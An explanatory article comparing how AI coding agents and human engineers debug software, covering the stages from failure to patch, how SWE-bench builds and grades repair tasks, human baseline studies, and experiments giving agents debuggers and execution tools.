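# How well AI models debug code compared with human software engineers, and whether the gap will close

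## What debugging involves and how it is tested in AI models

Debugging means finding out why a program doesn't work correctly and changing its code to fix it. Programmers have long done most of it by hand. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller cited a 2002 estimate that bugs cost the United States nearly 60 billion dollars a year, and complained that tracing a failure to its source was still as laborious as it had been fifty years earlier. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can now do much of this work. Debugging is a series of separate tasks, so how these models compare with human software engineers depends on the task, and most tests of AI models cover only some of them.

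### One bug from symptom to fix

The rule for leap years makes a convenient example, and Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use it throughout their review of how language models judge software. Years divisible by 4, such as 2024, have a 29 February. Century years such as 1900 do not, except that a century year divisible by 400, such as 2000, keeps the extra day. Suppose a programmer remembers the first two parts of the rule and forgets the third:

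```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

(The % sign gives the remainder of a division.) The missing exception is a bug, or fault, which is a mistake in code that can make a program behave wrongly. The function gives the right answer for 2024, 1900 and 2023, and the wrong answer only for years such as 2000.

Suppose a sign-up form uses this function to check dates of birth, and a user enters 29 February 2000. The function returns "false", a second function calculates that February 2000 had 28 days, and the form rejects the date. That rejection is the failure, the wrong behaviour that a person or a test observes. Zeller describes the path from bug to failure as a chain. The faulty code has to run, it has to put a wrong value into the program's memory (Zeller calls this an infection), and the wrong value has to reach something visible. The chain often breaks.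 If a user enters 15 February 2000, the same faulty line runs and leads to the same wrong count of 28 days, but the form accepts the date because 15 is less than 28. A program can therefore run for years without a failure and still contain bugs.

Getting from the rejected date to a corrected program takes six stages.

- **Noticing the failure.** The program does not crash, so no alarm goes off. The user has to know that the date is real, and then writes an issue report, a description of the failure addressed to the developers.
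- **Reproducing it.** A developer enters 29 February 2000 and sees the same rejection, then enters 29 February 2004 and sees the form accept it. A short automated test can repeat the check at will.
- **Locating the fault.** The failure shows in the form, but the form's code is fine. The developer follows the calls from the form to the function that counts days, and from there to `is_leap_year`. Researchers call this fault localisation.
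- **Explaining the root cause.** The root cause is the mistake that explains the failure, here the forgotten 400-year exception.
- **Patching.** The developer changes the code, in this case by adding the exception. The change is a patch.
- **Checking the patch.** The form must now accept 29 February 2000, and everything that worked before must still work. If 1900 has become a leap year, the patch has caused a regression.

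Locating a defect and explaining it are different tasks, because a developer can find the right line and still misread what is wrong with it. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of a widely used certificate for software testers, puts both under "diagnosis", between reproducing a failure and fixing the defect. A developer who knows only that the function fails for 2000 might add a special case for that year and leave 2400 broken. A proper explanation covers more than the case at hand. Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, uses "diagnosis" for a theory that explains what the developer has already seen and predicts what will happen next, including that the failure will disappear after the fix. The theory of the missing exception predicts that 2400 will fail too, which a developer can test in seconds.

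Developers therefore can't be sure of a cause before changing it. Reading the code, watching it run and comparing good runs with bad ones can all suggest possible causes. Zeller argues that proving one of them caused the failure requires two runs, one with the suspected fault and one without it, and the failure must occur only in the first. Programs suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a developer can repeat a run as often as necessary and change one thing at a time.

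(Terms vary in this field. ISTQB uses "root cause" for something further back, such as the situation that led the programmer to make the mistake. Studies of AI models nearly always mean the mistake in the code.)

### Where debugging ends

Debugging starts with a failure in an existing program, usually one that somebody else wrote, while writing new code starts with a description of what the program should do. Most of the effort in debugging can go into understanding the program before changing it. The two tasks overlap at the patching stage, since a patch is new code.

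In code review, a reviewer reads a proposed change, usually before it joins the shared codebase, and looks for problems in the code. An attentive reviewer could have spotted the missing exception in `is_leap_year` before any user had a date rejected. ISTQB counts review as static testing, meaning testing without running the program, and notes that a defect found this way only has to be removed, not reproduced or diagnosed, because the reviewer has already located it.

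### Coding agents and harnesses

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To debug a real program, it also needs a way to open files, run commands and see the results. Ordinary software called a harness provides this by passing the model's commands to a computer and returning the output. The harness also records the steps and stops the run at some limit. A model that uses a harness to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps is called a coding agent.

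Harnesses range from very simple to elaborate. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) analysed more than 16,000 repair attempts, all made with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is the command line. At each step the model writes a short piece of reasoning and a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. Shi and colleagues stopped each attempt at 250 steps or three dollars. Other harnesses add special commands for searching and editing code, or a web browser. Agentless, an older design, runs localisation, repair and validation as three fixed phases, so the model does not choose the order of work. A result from any of these systems depends on both the model and the harness.

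Handed the report about the rejected birthday, an agent might proceed like this:

1. Search the codebase for the words of the error message, and open the file that contains them.
2. Follow the function calls from the form to `is_leap_year`.
3. Run `is_leap_year(2000)` and get "false".
4. Edit the line.
5. Run the function again, along with whatever tests the project already has.
6. Submit the patch.

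The harness does not require the model to take step 3 or step 5, so the model can edit the code without first reproducing the failure.

In practice, agents rely heavily on the wording of the bug report or failing test. Shi and colleagues read 40 attempts in which the agent was given no extra hints about the fault's location. In 30 of them the agent began by searching for a name that appeared in the report or test, in seven it went straight to a file that the text pointed to, and in three it guessed the faulty class's name from the test's name. The agent then read further in 38 of the 40 attempts, and in 13 this led it to revise its first judgement about where the fault lay.

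### Turning a past fix into a test

To measure debugging, researchers need many bugs with known fixes. Open-source projects have many of these on record, because their developers propose changes publicly as pull requests, which others can review before merging them into the shared code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used these records to build *SWE-bench*, whose design became the standard for repair benchmarks.

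SWE-bench started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files, which suggests the developer had written tests for the fix. That left 11,407 candidates. For each one, the developer's tests were run on the original code without the fix and then with it. SWE-bench kept a candidate only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. It also excluded cases whose tests relied on names that the fix had introduced, since no one could guess those from the report. That left 2,294 tasks.

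In each task, the model receives the old code and the text of the issue report, without any comments posted after work on the original fix began. It does not receive the developer's patch or the new tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, check whether the model's patch solves the reported problem. Tests that passed both before and after the developer's fix must still pass, which guards against regressions. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 of these regression tests. The codebase the model must search averages 438,000 lines, while the developer's patch adds or removes an average of only 33.

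A program scores each patch. It restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files that the original developer had edited. The task counts as resolved only if every required test passes. A patch that cannot be applied to the old code, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, scores zero.

The leap-year bug shows how this plays out. Say the original developer added two tests with the fix, one that `is_leap_year(2000)` returns "true" and one that the form accepts 29 February 2000. The same files already held three tests, which check the function on 2024, 1900 and 2023. Six possible patches would fare as follows, with the outcomes named as Jimenez and colleagues name them:

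| Patch | Fail-to-pass tests passed (of 2) | Older tests passed (of 3) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 400-year exception | 2 | 3 | Resolved |
| Treat 2000 as a special case | 2 | 3 | Resolved |
| Drop the rule about centuries | 2 | 2 | Breaking resolved |
| Let the form accept 29 February in any year | 1 | 3 | Partially resolved |
| Reword the error message | 0 | 3 | No-op |
| Make the function always return "false" | 0 | 2 | Regression |

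Only the top two patches earn credit, and they earn the same credit, although the special case for 2000 rests on a wrong explanation and will fail again in 2400. The benchmark grades the patch and never looks at the diagnosis. (How often such patches slip through on real tasks is a matter for the section on fixing reported bugs.)

The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which a model's patch passes every required test. A model that attempts 200 tasks once each and succeeds on 130 would have a resolve rate of 65%. The other 70 tasks count equally as failures, whether the patch fails one test, fails several, or cannot be applied at all.

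A model can find the right code to change and still fail the task. In one real task, users of Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, had reported that it formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when they switched on a certain setting. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained, edited the correct function, but its patch made the function behave as though the setting were always on. The developer's patch checked the setting first. A test with the setting switched off exposed the mistake, so the attempt was scored as a failure.

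SWE-bench also tests more than debugging. Most of its issues concern bugs, but when Jimenez and colleagues counted the labels that projects had attached to them, they found 167 for new features and enhancements, compared with 442 for bugs and 39 for regressions. Most of the remaining labels do not indicate whether an issue concerns a bug.

### Who decides what is correct

Every stage of debugging depends on judging whether a program's behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that makes this judgement. It notes that where no written specification or automatic check will do, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for. In SWE-bench, the oracle is the hidden tests, so the judgement comes indirectly from the developer who wrote them.

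Anyone can look up whether a year is a leap year, but for most programs nobody has written down the right answers, so it matters a good deal where a verdict comes from. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what evidence one would use to defend it. A test of `is_leap_year(2000)` could rest on the published calendar rule, a separate calendar program, an earlier version of the same code, a person's word, or what a language model picked up in training. It could also rest only on what the function does today, in which case the test would record "false" as the correct answer. Such a test passes on the buggy code and fails once someone repairs it. A crash can also serve as an oracle and is easy to check for, but it would never reveal this bug.

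Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and found that just over half used methods that reach verdicts without any specification. These methods work on undocumented code, but they leave less to refer to when someone disputes a verdict. They can also copy the code's own mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which models wrote tests from faulty code. The tests inherited the faults, and the share of faults they detected dropped by more than 40%. When an agent passes tests it wrote from the code under suspicion, the result is therefore little evidence that the code is correct.

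Human-written tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* warned the people screening these tasks that the developer had written each test with one particular solution in mind. A test might, for example, require the exact wording of an error message that the issue report never mentions, and so fail an otherwise correct patch. Zeller argues that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", and somebody has to decide whether the unexpected behavior is acceptable.

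### What the model does not have to do

A benchmark's starting point settles how much of the debugging remains.

| What the model receives | Stages already done | Stages left |
|---|---|---|
| Issue report | Noticing; often part of reproducing and locating | Explaining, patching, checking, and whatever the report leaves open |
| Failing test | Noticing and reproducing | Locating, explaining, patching, checking for regressions |
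| Report plus the name of the faulty file or function | Noticing and most of locating | Explaining, patching, checking |
| Report plus a statement of the cause | Noticing and explaining | Finding the exact place, patching, checking |
| Code alone | None | All six |

SWE-bench starts from issue reports, which vary widely in how much they reveal about the bug. The Sphinx report included code for reproducing the failure and a snippet of the source that its author suspected, so much of the work of reproducing the failure and locating the fault was done before the model began. Defects4J, an older collection that now holds 854 bugs from Java programs, is commonly used with a failing test as the starting point. This test serves as an oracle that the agent can run at any time to check whether the known failure is gone.

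Researchers sometimes give a model extra information to find out which stage of debugging limits it. In one version of their benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues gave the model the files that the developer had edited. They called this "oracle" retrieval, which is unrelated to test oracles. Shi and colleagues gave agents the correct file, the correct function or a description of the cause, separately and in combination. In another experiment, they rewrote the issue reports to remove clues about the bug's location but keep the description of the failure.

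An agent given only code has no bug report to search for names and no test to satisfy. It has to work out what the program should do before it can call anything a bug. This task, called proactive bug finding, needs different benchmarks.

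## How well human engineers debug, and how much they differ

Human engineers also misdiagnose bugs and write patches that break other things. Comparing a model with them requires knowing how often this happens and how long people take, but this data is hard to get. For the experiment in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) contacted more than 2,000 developers on GitHub, advertised on freelance platforms and invited 89 engineers with experience in C, but only twelve people finished.

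### Twelve practitioners and 27 bugs

The twelve participants were one researcher and eleven professional engineers. They worked on 27 real bugs from `find` and `grep`, two widely used command-line programs that total about 36,000 lines of code. The code was new to them. For each bug they received a short report, the source code and a failing test, and they had to point out the faulty statements, explain the cause and write a patch.

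Participants reported spending an average of 32 minutes diagnosing a bug and 16 minutes patching it. The instructions suggested about 45 minutes per bug, which may have nudged people towards that total. The length of a fix was a poor guide to how hard the bug was to diagnose. Participants rated four bugs as very difficult to diagnose, and three of those needed only a one-line fix. One was a crash in `grep` that occurred far from the code that had corrupted the program's memory.

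On average, ten of the twelve engineers gave essentially the same explanation of a bug's cause. Those who disagreed were less confident in their explanations, at 2.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7 for the majority.

Their patches were less reliable. Of the 290 they submitted, 282 (97%) passed the failing test, but two of the researchers reviewed the patches and judged only 182 (63%) correct. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the problem, 19 suppressed the symptom (for instance, by deleting a failing check), and seven changed something that should have been left alone, such as a third-party library. Because of one bug, a user who asked `find` for files less than two days old got files exactly two days old, and searches for older files went wrong in the same way. One incorrect patch fixed only the first kind of search.

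The human success rate therefore depends on how the patches are judged. It is 97% by the test available to participants and 63% by expert review. Twelve people working on 27 bugs could have produced 324 patches, so 34 are missing. Benchmarks for models count a missing patch as a failure. Applying that rule here lowers the reviewed rate to 56%, although some participants may not have reached every bug.

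To find the cause of a bug, participants mostly followed the failing run forwards step by step or read the code until they understood it. For crashes, they often worked backwards from the point where the program stopped. They seldom relied on memories of earlier bugs. For the median bug, only a quarter of participants believed that a tool could ever fix it reliably. A common reason for doubt was that no tool would have a complete specification of what the program should do.

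### How the time divides between locating and fixing

Böhme's participants spent two thirds of their time on diagnosis, which covers locating and explaining the fault. In earlier research that Shi and colleagues cite, finding the fault likewise took more than half of debugging time. Results were more uneven in a survey of everyday bugs. Hirsch and Hofer (2021), in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, asked programmers about the bug they had fixed most recently and received 102 answers, 84% of them about commercial software. The table gives the median and then the mean, in hours.

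| Kind of bug | Answers | Reproducing | Locating | Fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic (the code does not do what its author intended) | 71 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 1.0 / 1.5 |
| Concurrency (parts running at the same time interfere) | 9 | 2.0 / 10.3 | 4.0 / 11.7 | 1.0 / 7.3 |
| Memory | 7 | 5.0 / 19.1 | 4.0 / 24.8 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Other, such as build scripts and documentation | 15 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 2.4 |
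| All | 102 | 0.5 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 4.4 | 1.0 / 2.1 |

The median time to locate a bug is no longer than the median time to fix one, but the mean is twice as long because a few bugs take days to locate. The 16 memory and concurrency bugs account for about 60% of all the hours spent locating bugs, as calculated from the averages. Respondents also found locating the hardest part. Only 39% said their bug was easy or very easy to locate, compared with 71% for reproducing it and 68% for fixing it.

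The exact hours deserve little weight, because most of the respondents were former fellow students of the researchers and estimated their times afterwards. The skew matters more, because a tool that locates faults instantly would save an hour on the typical bug and several days on a rare one, and a benchmark of typical bugs would hardly reflect the larger saving.

### Are the best debuggers many times faster than the worst?

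McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls a tenfold difference between programmers with equal experience "one of the most replicated results in software engineering research". The best-known figure, which is larger and concerns debugging specifically, comes from an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant described in 1968 in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*.

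They wanted to know whether programmers worked faster at an interactive terminal ("online") or by handing in jobs to be run ("offline"). Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the path through a maze. Each person debugged one program online and the other offline, where results took two hours to come back. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the maze program, the slowest took 26 hours and the fastest took one.

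In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Lampson replied to the first report of the experiment that such a small sample with such a wide spread could give only qualitative indications. Dickey reexamined the raw data in *Programmer Variability* (1981) and found that the 170-hour programmer had worked offline in machine language, while the six-hour programmer had worked online in a high-level language. Prechelt recalculated the ratio step by step in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999).

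| Who is compared | Slowest to fastest |
|---|---|
| All twelve programmers, as published | 28:1 |
| Only programmers working under the same condition (Prechelt) | 14:1 |
| The same, without those who used machine-level languages (Prechelt) | 9.5:1 |
| After allowing for working condition, language and prior experience with the system (Dickey) | about 5:1 |

Two features of the design make even the lower figures less reliable as measures of debugging skill. The offline hours included time spent waiting, so ten runs could add twenty hours to a person's total. Participants also debugged their own programs, so careless coders had more bugs to remove, and the ratio reflects skill at writing code as well as skill at debugging it.

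The ratio of slowest to fastest also tends to grow with the size of the group, since a larger group is more likely to contain somebody exceptionally slow. Prechelt therefore split each group into a slower and a faster half and compared the typical member of each. For the debugging tasks in the 1960s experiment, the ratio between halves was at most 3.3 for algebra and 2.4 for the maze. Prechelt also collected working times for 61 tasks from other experiments, with 614 participants. The slower half usually took no more than twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. In a 1984 study by DeMarco and Lister of 166 professionals from 35 organisations, the ratio between halves was 1.9.

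Debugging varied more than most other work in Prechelt's collection. In one debugging group, the slowest quarter took 11.4 times as long as the fastest. Most participants in these experiments were students with similar training, so working engineers may well differ more. *Substantiating programmer variability* (Curtis, 1981) accepted Dickey's criticism but still presented other data as evidence of "enormous variability". The disagreement is partly about which people to compare. In a pilot for the Böhme experiment, five graduate students who rated their own C as advanced or expert worked seven hours each and produced five patches in total. That is nearly nine times as long per patch as the professionals' average of about 48 minutes per bug.

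Studies agree more about where the spread comes from. Sackman and colleagues described a long tail of poor performances, and Prechelt found in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend* that the highest ratios in their data usually came from one very slow person. The large ratios therefore mostly reflect people who got stuck. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), an account of a study at the Software Engineering Institute, similarly reports from a larger set of records that a few very low performances explained most of the differences, while exceptionally high ones explained little. The researcher told the podcast Changelog that the records came from a course on personal working methods that had run for 20 years. They cover writing whole programs, so they are only indirect evidence about debugging.

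The same study found that lasting differences between programmers accounted for only half of the variation in effort. The rest was day-to-day variation within individual programmers, and the same people were rarely the best or the worst.

### What "top-percentile debugger" can mean

These numbers limit any claim that a model debugs better or worse than the top 1% of engineers. A random group of 12 engineers has only an 11% chance of including anyone from the top 1%. A 50% chance requires 69 engineers, and the largest group in Prechelt's collection had 38.

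Measuring engineers only once would also pick out the wrong people. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and half of its variance is day-to-day luck, in line with the finding above. We should then expect someone who scores exactly at the 99th percentile on one task to score at about the 88th on the next. Finding the real top percentile would require testing hundreds of engineers on several bugs each.

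It would also require deciding what to rank. Most of these comparisons rank people by time, but you can't infer quality from time unless everyone had to finish the job properly. On Böhme's bugs, an engineer who stopped as soon as the failing test passed could look very fast despite having broken something else.

The existing data support claims about the fastest quarter of a particular group on a particular set of bugs. In everyday use, "top debugger" more often means the colleague who gets the bugs everyone else has given up on. Neither Sackman nor Böhme selected participants that way, and the `find` and `grep` bugs took under an hour each on average, so such a person would have had little chance to stand out.

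### How long fixes take in a real project

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, keeps a public record of its bugs. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,225 tickets opened there between August 2021 and August 2026. The project classified 1,988 as bugs and closed 947 of these as fixed. The median fixed bug took 5.3 days from report to fix and involved four participants and five comments. For the 22% that took more than a month, the median was 121 days.

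These are calendar times, which include nights, weekends, discussion, review and the wait for someone to start on the bug, so they cannot be compared with the 48 minutes of work that Böhme's participants averaged. A model that produces a patch in ten minutes would not reduce the 5.3 days to ten minutes, because people still have to agree that the behaviour is wrong and that the patch is acceptable. The median also excludes bugs that were still unfixed at the time of the count.

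### Three kinds of human baseline

A human baseline is the human performance with which a model's result is compared. The term covers three different things.

**People timed on the task.** Böhme's experiment is of this kind. It gives real times and real error rates, and it is expensive: twelve participants spent 29 working days on 27 bugs. (Experiments that give the same tasks to people and to models appear in the section on direct comparisons.)

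SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by people, labels each task with an annotator's estimate of how long it would take. Such estimates are easy to collect because nobody has to do the task, but their errors can be hard to detect. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on these tasks, using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet that newer ones have since overtaken. It found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although the original fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file. Annotators had estimated under 15 minutes for four of the 12 and under an hour for the other eight. Engineers might really finish them that quickly, in which case the tasks expose a weakness of the agents, or the annotators might have underestimated the time. Timing engineers on the tasks could settle which explanation is right.

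Most benchmarks take their tasks from developers' past work, so each task comes with a human answer. This baseline takes the least effort to obtain, but it is also the easiest to misread, because the way the tasks are chosen determines the human score before any model runs.

On SWE-bench the human score is 100% by construction, since every task comes with a developer's fix that passes the tests. Patel and colleagues' benchmark, Foresight-SWE, pairs a change to a project with a later change that repaired a defect in the first one. The agent has to make the first change, and hidden tests check whether its code avoids the defect. A pair qualifies only if the original author's code fails those tests, so the human score is 0% by construction.

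We can learn little about people from either number, as a hypothetical project shows. Its developers write 100 bugs in a year, catch 60 before merging the code, and later fix 30 of the other 40.

| Measure | Bugs it covers | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of fixed bugs | The 30 that developers fixed | 100% |
| Benchmark of missed bugs | The same 30 | 0% |
| Bugs caught before merging | All 100 | 60% |
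| Escaped bugs fixed later | The 40 that slipped through | 75% |

The same developers score 100% on one benchmark and 0% on the other, even though both use the same 30 bugs. Their actual rates, 60% and 75%, can't be calculated from either benchmark because both leave out the 60 bugs the developers caught early and the ten they never fixed.

A model's result is easy to misjudge against such a baseline. Claude Opus 5, the best of eleven models on Foresight-SWE in 2026, completed the task and avoided the defect in 24.5% of cases. The original authors scored zero, but this does not show that the model has more foresight than they did, because the benchmark leaves out all the changes they got right and a model might have got wrong. Similarly, a 65% resolve rate on SWE-bench does not mean that a model is 35 points behind an engineer, because the 100% baseline is the result of a whole project, whose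 members could choose their bugs, ask each other questions and take months. An individual engineer who had to attempt every task alone would score lower, though how much lower can't be determined from the record.

### The maintainer and the newcomer

Even a timed baseline depends on how well the person already knows the code. In the `find` bug described earlier, the program calls one function twice to read the user's search option. The first call moves a marker past the minus sign in "-2", so the second call reads only "2" and the program looks for files exactly two days old. A newcomer has to discover that the function is called twice and that it moves the marker, while someone who maintains the program may remember both facts on reading the bug report.

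Böhme and colleagues didn't time any maintainers, so the maintainer's time here is hypothetical. If the newcomer takes 32 minutes to diagnose the bug, the average in the experiment, and the maintainer takes five, then a model that needs 15 minutes is about twice as fast as one skilled engineer and a third as fast as the other.

There is some evidence that knowledge of the code matters this much. Participants who found a bug very difficult often blamed missing documentation for functions, options or data structures, which is the kind of thing a maintainer already knows. Böhme and colleagues also cite Gilmore, who argued that experts succeed at debugging because they understand programs better, and that their debugging technique is no better. More than half of the incorrect patches broke existing behaviour, and someone who knew what else relied on that code might have avoided some of those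 mistakes.

The historical record has the opposite bias, because the person who fixed a given Django bug may have worked on the project for years. The same performance by a model can therefore look better when compared with a timed newcomer than with the record.

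## Locating the faulty code once a failure is known

As of October 2026, AI models can find a single planted mistake in a short program almost every time, usually without running it. In large codebases, agents nearly always open the right file unaided, but finding the right lines is harder. Even telling an agent exactly where the bug is raises its repair rate by only a few percentage points, because it still has to work out what is wrong.

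### Files, functions and lines

A model can locate a fault at the file, function, or line level. For the rejected birthday, the correct answers would be the file that holds `is_leap_year`, the function itself, and the line with the incomplete rule. Researchers usually take the correct answer from the developer's patch and count how often a model's first guess matches it.

Shi and colleagues found limits to that convention when they examined the patches. In SWE-bench Verified, 20% of the developers' patches only add lines, as do 29% in Defects4J, so no existing line can be the right answer for those bugs. Many bugs also have several good fixes, so a line-level score can mark a useful answer as wrong. When a model repaired the same bug more than once, its patches changed different lines in about four cases out of ten, and different files in about one in ten.

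Before language models, a common automated method ranked lines by which tests executed them. The tool runs every test, records which lines each one reaches, and gives the highest scores to lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. It doesn't consider what the code means, which is a weakness in the birthday form example. Suppose one test enters 29 February 2004 and passes, and another enters 29 February 2000 and fails. Both tests run the faulty line in `is_leap_year`. Only the failing test runs the line that displays the rejection, so that line gets the higher score although nothing is wrong with it. A third test that correctly rejects 30 February would run both lines, so it would narrow the gap between their scores but not close it.

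### Finding a fault by reading

A model that reads code without running it has to work out what the code will do. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, measured this skill with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Given a function and an input, the model had to predict the output. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, was right 81% of the time, and Code Llama 34B, a smaller model with public weights, 46%. Newer reasoning models score 93 to 98%, according to results cited by Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*

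Daxerer and colleagues tested whether models could now locate bugs by reading code alone. They took solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and made copies with one mistake planted in a single line. Each mistake was one of five kinds: a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong logical condition, a wrong variable, or a constant returned in place of a calculated result. This produced 610 faulty programs from 144 exercises. The median solution had 8 lines for easy exercises and 19 for hard ones.

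Because solutions to these exercises are public, a model might recognise one from its training data and spot the altered line by comparison. The researchers therefore rewrote each program in five ways that left its behaviour unchanged:

- replacing variable names with single letters
- disguising constants and splitting expressions into several steps
- restructuring loops and wrapping conditions in double negations
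- padding the program with irrelevant code and comments
- mixing all of these techniques.

They kept a rewritten program only if its correct version still passed the tests, its faulty version failed at the same point as before, and undoing the planted mistake fixed the faulty version. That left 3,022 programs.

One exercise asks for the largest profit from buying a share and selling it later. The program goes through the prices in order, keeping the lowest price so far in `mi` and the best profit so far in `ans`. This is the faulty version:

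```
ans, mi = 0, inf
for v in prices:
    ans = max(ans, v + mi)
    mi = min(mi, v)
```

The third line should contain `v - mi`. With prices of 3, 8 and 5, the correct program finds a profit of 5 on the second day and nothing better on the third. The faulty program adds the first price to the starting value of `mi`, which is infinity, so its answer becomes infinite and stays that way. A model could find the mistake by running the program once and seeing an infinite profit, or by noticing that profit is a difference, not a sum.

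In one rewritten version, the faulty line becomes three:

```
_frag_1 = (v + mi)
_frag_2 = max(ans, _frag_1)
ans = _frag_2
```

Daxerer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the faulty line or either line next to it. If only the exact line counts, the accuracy of Luna 6, an OpenAI model, on rewritten programs drops from 96.7% to 89.4%. The more generous rule seems fair, because in 133 of 135 checked answers that named a neighbouring line, the model's explanation identified the planted mistake.

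The other two models were Sol 6.1, also from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model with public weights. Each model received the exercise's description and the numbered lines of code, but not the failing test. The prompt stated that the program contained one bug. In some runs the model could execute scripts and use a debugger, and in others the prompt urged it to do so. The table shows the percentage of faults located.

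| Model | Original programs, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Renaming the variables hardly affected accuracy, and neither did padding the programs to five times their length. Restructuring loops and conditions did more damage, lowering the accuracy of Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 by between 2.1 and 3.8 points. In about 70% of their new mistakes, the models picked a condition that the rewriting had wrapped in a double negation, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Daxerer and colleagues suggest that a model told to expect exactly one bug may mistake an odd-looking but harmless negation for it. These losses are far smaller than in an earlier study they cite, where rewriting the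 code made models from around March 2025 miss 78% of the faults they had previously found. The programs in that study were also much longer, averaging 250 lines.

### Running the program or stepping through it

Code that looks wrong may work, and running it can show whether it does. The simplest test is a short script that calls the program with a chosen input and prints the result. A debugger gives finer control. It pauses the program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, shows the value of each variable, and then runs the program one line at a time.

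*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gave agents access to pdb, the standard Python debugger. In its example, a program meant to find the median fare in a table crashes because there is no column called "Price", and the error message does not list the columns that do exist. The agent pauses the program at the faulty line, prints the column names, finds "prix", and corrects the code. Microsoft Research (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a shopping cart written for an old version of Python gave wrong totals because the newer version rounds halves differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the debugger to test its theory about the rounding before changing the code.

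On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, debugger access raised the repair rates of the reasoning models o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lowered those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Claude's rate rose from 37.2% to 48.4% (Willison, 2025), and reached 52.1% when the debugger became available only after five attempts to rewrite the code. Even so, agents rarely fixed more than half of the bugs. Microsoft's project summary, *Debug-gym*, attributed this to a shortage of training data that shows debugging as a sequence of decisions.

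Claude's eleven-point gain probably overstates what the debugger contributed. Without the debugger, the agent could only view files, edit them and run the tests, so it had no easy way to inspect a running program. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a command line where it could run any script. Adding pdb then raised its success rate on SWE-bench Lite only from 43.3% to 44.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 55.0% to 55.8%, while the average cost per task rose from $1.02 to $1.62.

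The extra cost arose because stepping through a program line by line is an inefficient way to collect information. Each debugger command requires another call to the model and returns little information. On one task, the agent exchanged 29 messages with the debugger without making clear progress. Xiang and colleagues therefore built a tool that reports a whole function call at once: the values that went in, the lines that ran, the variables that changed and the value that came out. With this tool the agent fixed 63.8% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.28, so information from the running program did help Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

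Debug2Fix, another system from 2026, has a separate agent step through the code in a debugger and blocks all edits until the main agent has consulted that agent. *Interactive Debugging for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate on a set of Java bugs from 75.7% to 85.5%, and GPT-5's from 60.2% to 73.1%. On a set of Python tasks, GPT-5 gained only five percentage points. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the debugger and how much from the second agent and the rule against hasty edits.

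*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) is a cleaner comparison because it gave agents either a command line or a debugger and kept nearly everything else the same. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-OSS-120B fixed 56.7% of tasks with the command line and 40.3% with the debugger. For Nemotron-3-Ultra, the rates were 56.7% and 49.6%. Agents with both tools did no better than agents with only the command line.

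In any single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved some tasks that the command-line agent missed, which might suggest that each tool suits certain bugs. Repeated runs showed that most of this was luck. Two command-line runs of GPT-OSS-120B solved 64.7% of tasks between them, while one run with each tool solved 60.0%. (The models may simply have had more practice with command lines in training, and few of the tasks needed large fixes.)

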